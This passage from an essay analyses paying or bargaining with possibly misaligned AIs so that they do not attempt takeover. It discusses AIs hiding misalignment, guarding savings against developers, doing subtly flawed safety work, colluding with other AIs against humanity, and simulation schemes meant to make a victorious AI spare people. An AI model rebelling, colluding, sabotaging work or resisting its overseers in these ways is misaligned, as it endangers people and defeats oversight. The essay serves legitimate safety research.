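Both sides also have to allow for broken promises. Suppose that, in the even contest between a linear AI and people with square-root utility, a side whose partner cheats gets nothing. If each side thinks the other is 90% likely to comply, the AI needs 56% of the resources and people need 31%, so they can still agree. If each thinks the other is 80% likely to comply, the AI needs 63% and people need 39%, which adds up to more than 100%, so they can't agree.

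An AI has good reasons for doubt. Its developers control nearly everything it sees and can train false beliefs into it, so it may suspect that an offer is only a test. Pan adds that AIs can't legally own property or enforce contracts, and that even an honest company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future. Most of the resources would have to come from people who do not exist yet.

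Negotiating is risky for the AI because it could reveal that the AI is misaligned. Pan suggests telling AIs to negotiate as if they were misaligned even when they are not. The talks would then reveal nothing unless the AI accepted a deal.

Pan also favours payments that people can make soon and can't take back. These could work well for an AI that wants something modest. But a linear AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would gain almost nothing from what a company could pay it this year. Developers also can't build a record of handing over half the universe, as they can with paying $394 on time.

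People have at least as much reason to doubt the AI. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, so it would have no practical reason to spend a large part of the universe on people.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful. Using a simple economic model, Thompson finds that an AI seeking to acquire resources would stop short of taking everything under surprisingly weak conditions. Part of the reasoning is that a ruler who takes a share of everything a society produces loses out if that society collapses. But this protects people only while they produce something that the AI could not get more efficiently without them.

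Paying an AI could make it easier for the AI to cheat. Like the linear power that won the race and owed its rival half, a linear AI that owned half of everything would risk its share to get the rest if its odds of winning were better than even, and its new wealth would probably improve those odds. Small wages are much safer. Thornley and MacAskill compare them to expensive wine that a dictator might give his generals, which makes the generals less keen on a coup without giving them more troops.

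People could promise the AI a large amount of resources and still keep control of them by making the paperclips themselves, or by handing over most of the resources only after building strong defences. But the more control people keep, the more reason the AI has to doubt that they will honour the promise. For a linear AI, trust therefore seems a more serious obstacle than the size of the offer, because a larger offer cannot make up for a lack of trust.

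### Whether people should accept

Even a deal that both sides would keep could be a bad one. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and flourish might happily give up most of the galaxies to secure that. A total utilitarian who values resources linearly would gain nothing by trading an even chance of keeping the whole universe for a guaranteed half of it.

What the AI would do with its share also matters. Using it to make paperclips would waste resources but hurt nobody. Pan gives the example of an early AI that wants to rule sadistically over digital minds, and suggests that people might rather risk a takeover by a later AI than give this one a share. In practice, people would probably be too unsure of either AI's values to decide on that basis.

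If AIs have interests that matter morally, they may also deserve a wage for their work, whether or not paying them prevents a rebellion. This moral argument supports ordinary wages much more clearly than it supports handing over half the universe. That decision would affect everyone, and no company has the right to make it alone.

### Objections to relying on risk-averse AIs

Training AIs to be risk-averse looks attractive because linear AIs are so hard to pay, but it might not stop an extremely powerful AI from rebelling if the AI is nearly certain that it could take over. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 that was certain of receiving $800 would rebel only if its chance of success was above 99.97%. If it thought payment was only 99% likely, that threshold would fall to about 99%.

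Thornley and MacAskill accept that small payments would not hold a linear AI back. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first, including the same AI at an earlier stage of training, when it would have to consider that an apparent opportunity might be a test. Those AIs could then help align the more powerful ones.

A risk-averse AI might also try to take over because it feared a catastrophe. In one of the paper's examples, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and a dollar can add a blue one or prevent a red one. There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. A successful takeover would prevent the catastrophe, so the AI could cut the risk to 10% by rebelling.

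The AI still cooperates, because it prefers a slightly higher chance of making the catastrophe less bad to a slightly lower chance of preventing it. With a 51% chance of payment, it would face the catastrophe with no money 9.8% of the time. Another 10.2% of the time, it would face the catastrophe with $394 to spend on blue paperclips, which would make the catastrophe about 98% less bad by its standards.

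A takeover would also protect the AI's plans from unpredictable human behaviour, and risk-averse AIs dislike unpredictability. According to the paper, this barely changes the payment needed to prevent a rebellion. If a successful rebellion would produce 1,000 paperclips, the payment rises only from 392.95 paperclips to 393.18, however unpredictable people are.

In online discussion of the paper, one critic noted that the developers could cut off the AI's pay or seize its savings at any time, through error or a change of politics. Over many years, this risk might add up to more than the risk of one escape attempt. Thornley replied that the AI cares almost entirely about its next $400 or so. At $10 a day, it would have that in 40 days, while an escape attempt would put it in danger right away.

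This reply works best if the AI spends its money quickly. If it has $1,000 saved, losing all of it would be more than 20,000 times as bad as failing to gain another $400. A cautious AI with savings could become strongly motivated to protect them from its developers. Paying it in things it can use immediately, or in assets the developers can't seize, would reduce this motive.

Another critic worried that risk-averse AIs would only postpone a takeover. They might accept the pay, or do nothing, until AIs were powerful enough to rebel safely. A bolder AI might try too early and fail, alerting everyone to the danger. The critic thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence from an AI that had accepted a deal.

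Thornley answered that people would have to run a real risk to get this evidence, because even a linear AI would not attempt a takeover without some chance of success. A failed attempt might also be ambiguous, and a company could dismiss it as a malfunction or keep it quiet. Anyone with access to a risk-averse AI could run a simple test by giving it some money, telling it to donate the money to a particular charity, and promising not to punish it for doing something else. A misaligned AI would spend the money on its own goals.

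The critic still expected a failed takeover to be more convincing, but on balance preferred risk-averse AIs, perhaps with some risk-neutral ones for experiments. The critic also suspected that training might produce AIs too cautious to accept any deal. This is a serious possibility because confessing to hidden goals is also a gamble.

Paid AIs might also do work that looks good but isn't, especially in safety research, where people may not spot the flaws in time. Thornley and MacAskill suggest adding a bonus that people pay once they can judge the work. If that took five years, the $394 would have to grow to about $633. The AI would then want people to survive and to approve of its work. But people may not get a second chance if they act on bad advice before they can judge it.

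### Two linear AIs with different goals

A misaligned AI might have to bargain with other AIs as well as with people. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and both are linear. Each has a 50% chance of winning 100 units of resources, and each unit makes one paperclip or one staple. Each AI would get 50 units on average from the contest and 50 from an even split, so neither gains from insurance. The table shows how other motives could still lead them to agree.

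| Situation | Each AI's expected value from the contest | Each AI's value from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 50 | 50 |
| A fight would destroy 20 units | 40 | 50 |
| Each AI has more use for a different half of the units | 50 | 75 |
| A third party has a 20% chance of winning unless the two AIs join forces | 40 | 50 |

In the third row, a unit is worth 1.5 to the AI that has more use for it and 0.5 to the other. As in the earlier races, a deal made after the contest would come too late.

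The third party could be humanity. Two AIs that gain nothing from insuring each other could still gain by working together to keep people from controlling the resources. We therefore can't rely on linear AIs with different goals to keep one another in check.

The two parties might enforce their deal by building a new AI to act for both. But if they told it to maximise a weighted sum of paperclips and staples, and each unit of resources could make either, it would make only the one with the larger weight. To get an even split, they would have to give it fixed shares of the resources to spend on each goal.

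### Insurance across possible outcomes

Some writers propose that people and AIs could insure each other without signing a contract. Whichever side won would honour the other's interests, because the other would have done the same if it had won.

In *Even if we lose, we win*, Rogers starts with Alice and Bob, who have logarithmic utility and $10 each. A coin flip will give one of them another $10. Each values the gamble the same as having $14.14 for certain, but each would have $15 for certain if they agreed to split the prize equally. Rogers argues that if they could read each other's source code, the winner would pay the loser even without a prior agreement.

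Suppose there is a 10% chance that people build an aligned AI and a 90% chance that they build one that wants paperclips and has logarithmic utility. On Rogers's view, either AI would give 10% of the universe to human values and 90% to paperclips. One commenter objected that this creates no more utopia on average. Rogers agreed, but greatly preferred a guaranteed 10% to a 90% chance of extinction.

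Rogers's even-handed version requires both sides to be risk-averse. A linear paperclip maker would gain nothing from it, but it might accept a better offer. Suppose people promise it 10% of the universe if they win, and it promises them 1% if it wins. Its expected share rises from 90% to 90.1%. People's expected share falls from 10% to 9.9%, but with square-root utility, the guaranteed share they would value as much as the gamble rises from 1% to 3.4%.

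*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a scheme of this kind meant to work on a linear AI. If people align AI and settle much of the universe, they would run many realistic simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. If a misaligned AI took over a simulated Earth and left its people alive and free, the simulators would reward it with ten real planets. Otherwise, it could expect at most a computer to run on.

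A misaligned AI that had just taken over the real Earth would have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations. By sparing humanity, it would lose one planet if its world was real and gain ten if its world was simulated. A linear AI should therefore spare people if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation of this kind is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Matolcsi acknowledges that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who would give up ten planets to save one.

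Nate Soares, a critic of such proposals whom Matolcsi quotes, objects that people's chances of success may be far too small. If success needed 75 separate coin flips to go right, the survivors could not offer enough to secure even one star for those who failed. Matolcsi replies that we should consider the chance of success for civilisations roughly like ours, perhaps judged from 200 years ago, and that this is unlikely to be so tiny. Soares also doubts that survivors could guess what an unknown AI would want, but in the simulations they could watch what each AI tried to do and reward it accordingly.

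Sparing Earth might also mean an AI gives up more than one planet, because it could have to delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, and thinks survivors could give it more than that in return. But the scheme would not stop an AI from killing many people during the takeover if that improved its chances of winning.

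These proposals depend on decision theory as well as attitudes to risk. Rogers assumes that each AI can predict the other and will give up some of its gains after it has won, as in counterfactual mugging. An AI that followed causal decision theory would refuse. Some commenters expect advanced AIs to adopt a theory that lets them cooperate, while others reply that an AI starting from causal decision theory might never adopt one. Some AIs may also use such reasoning to exploit less sophisticated civilisations.

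Rogers's argument also requires that alignment could really have succeeded. If every attempt would have failed for the same reason, the paperclip maker could conclude that there was never a winner to repay it. Rogers therefore suggests using a quantum random number generator to choose which alignment plan researchers pursue, so that different plans are tried in different branches of the universe. A commenter doubted that this would improve the odds enough to matter.

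Matolcsi's scheme depends less on which decision theory the AI uses. Even an AI that follows causal decision theory has an ordinary reason to earn the reward, as long as it takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation and cares about resources outside its own world. The survivors face the harder choice, because they would be rewarding simulated AIs after their own world was already safe. Matolcsi promises to contribute if he is among them, and hopes that an AI deciding what to do with humanity will read the promise and believe it.
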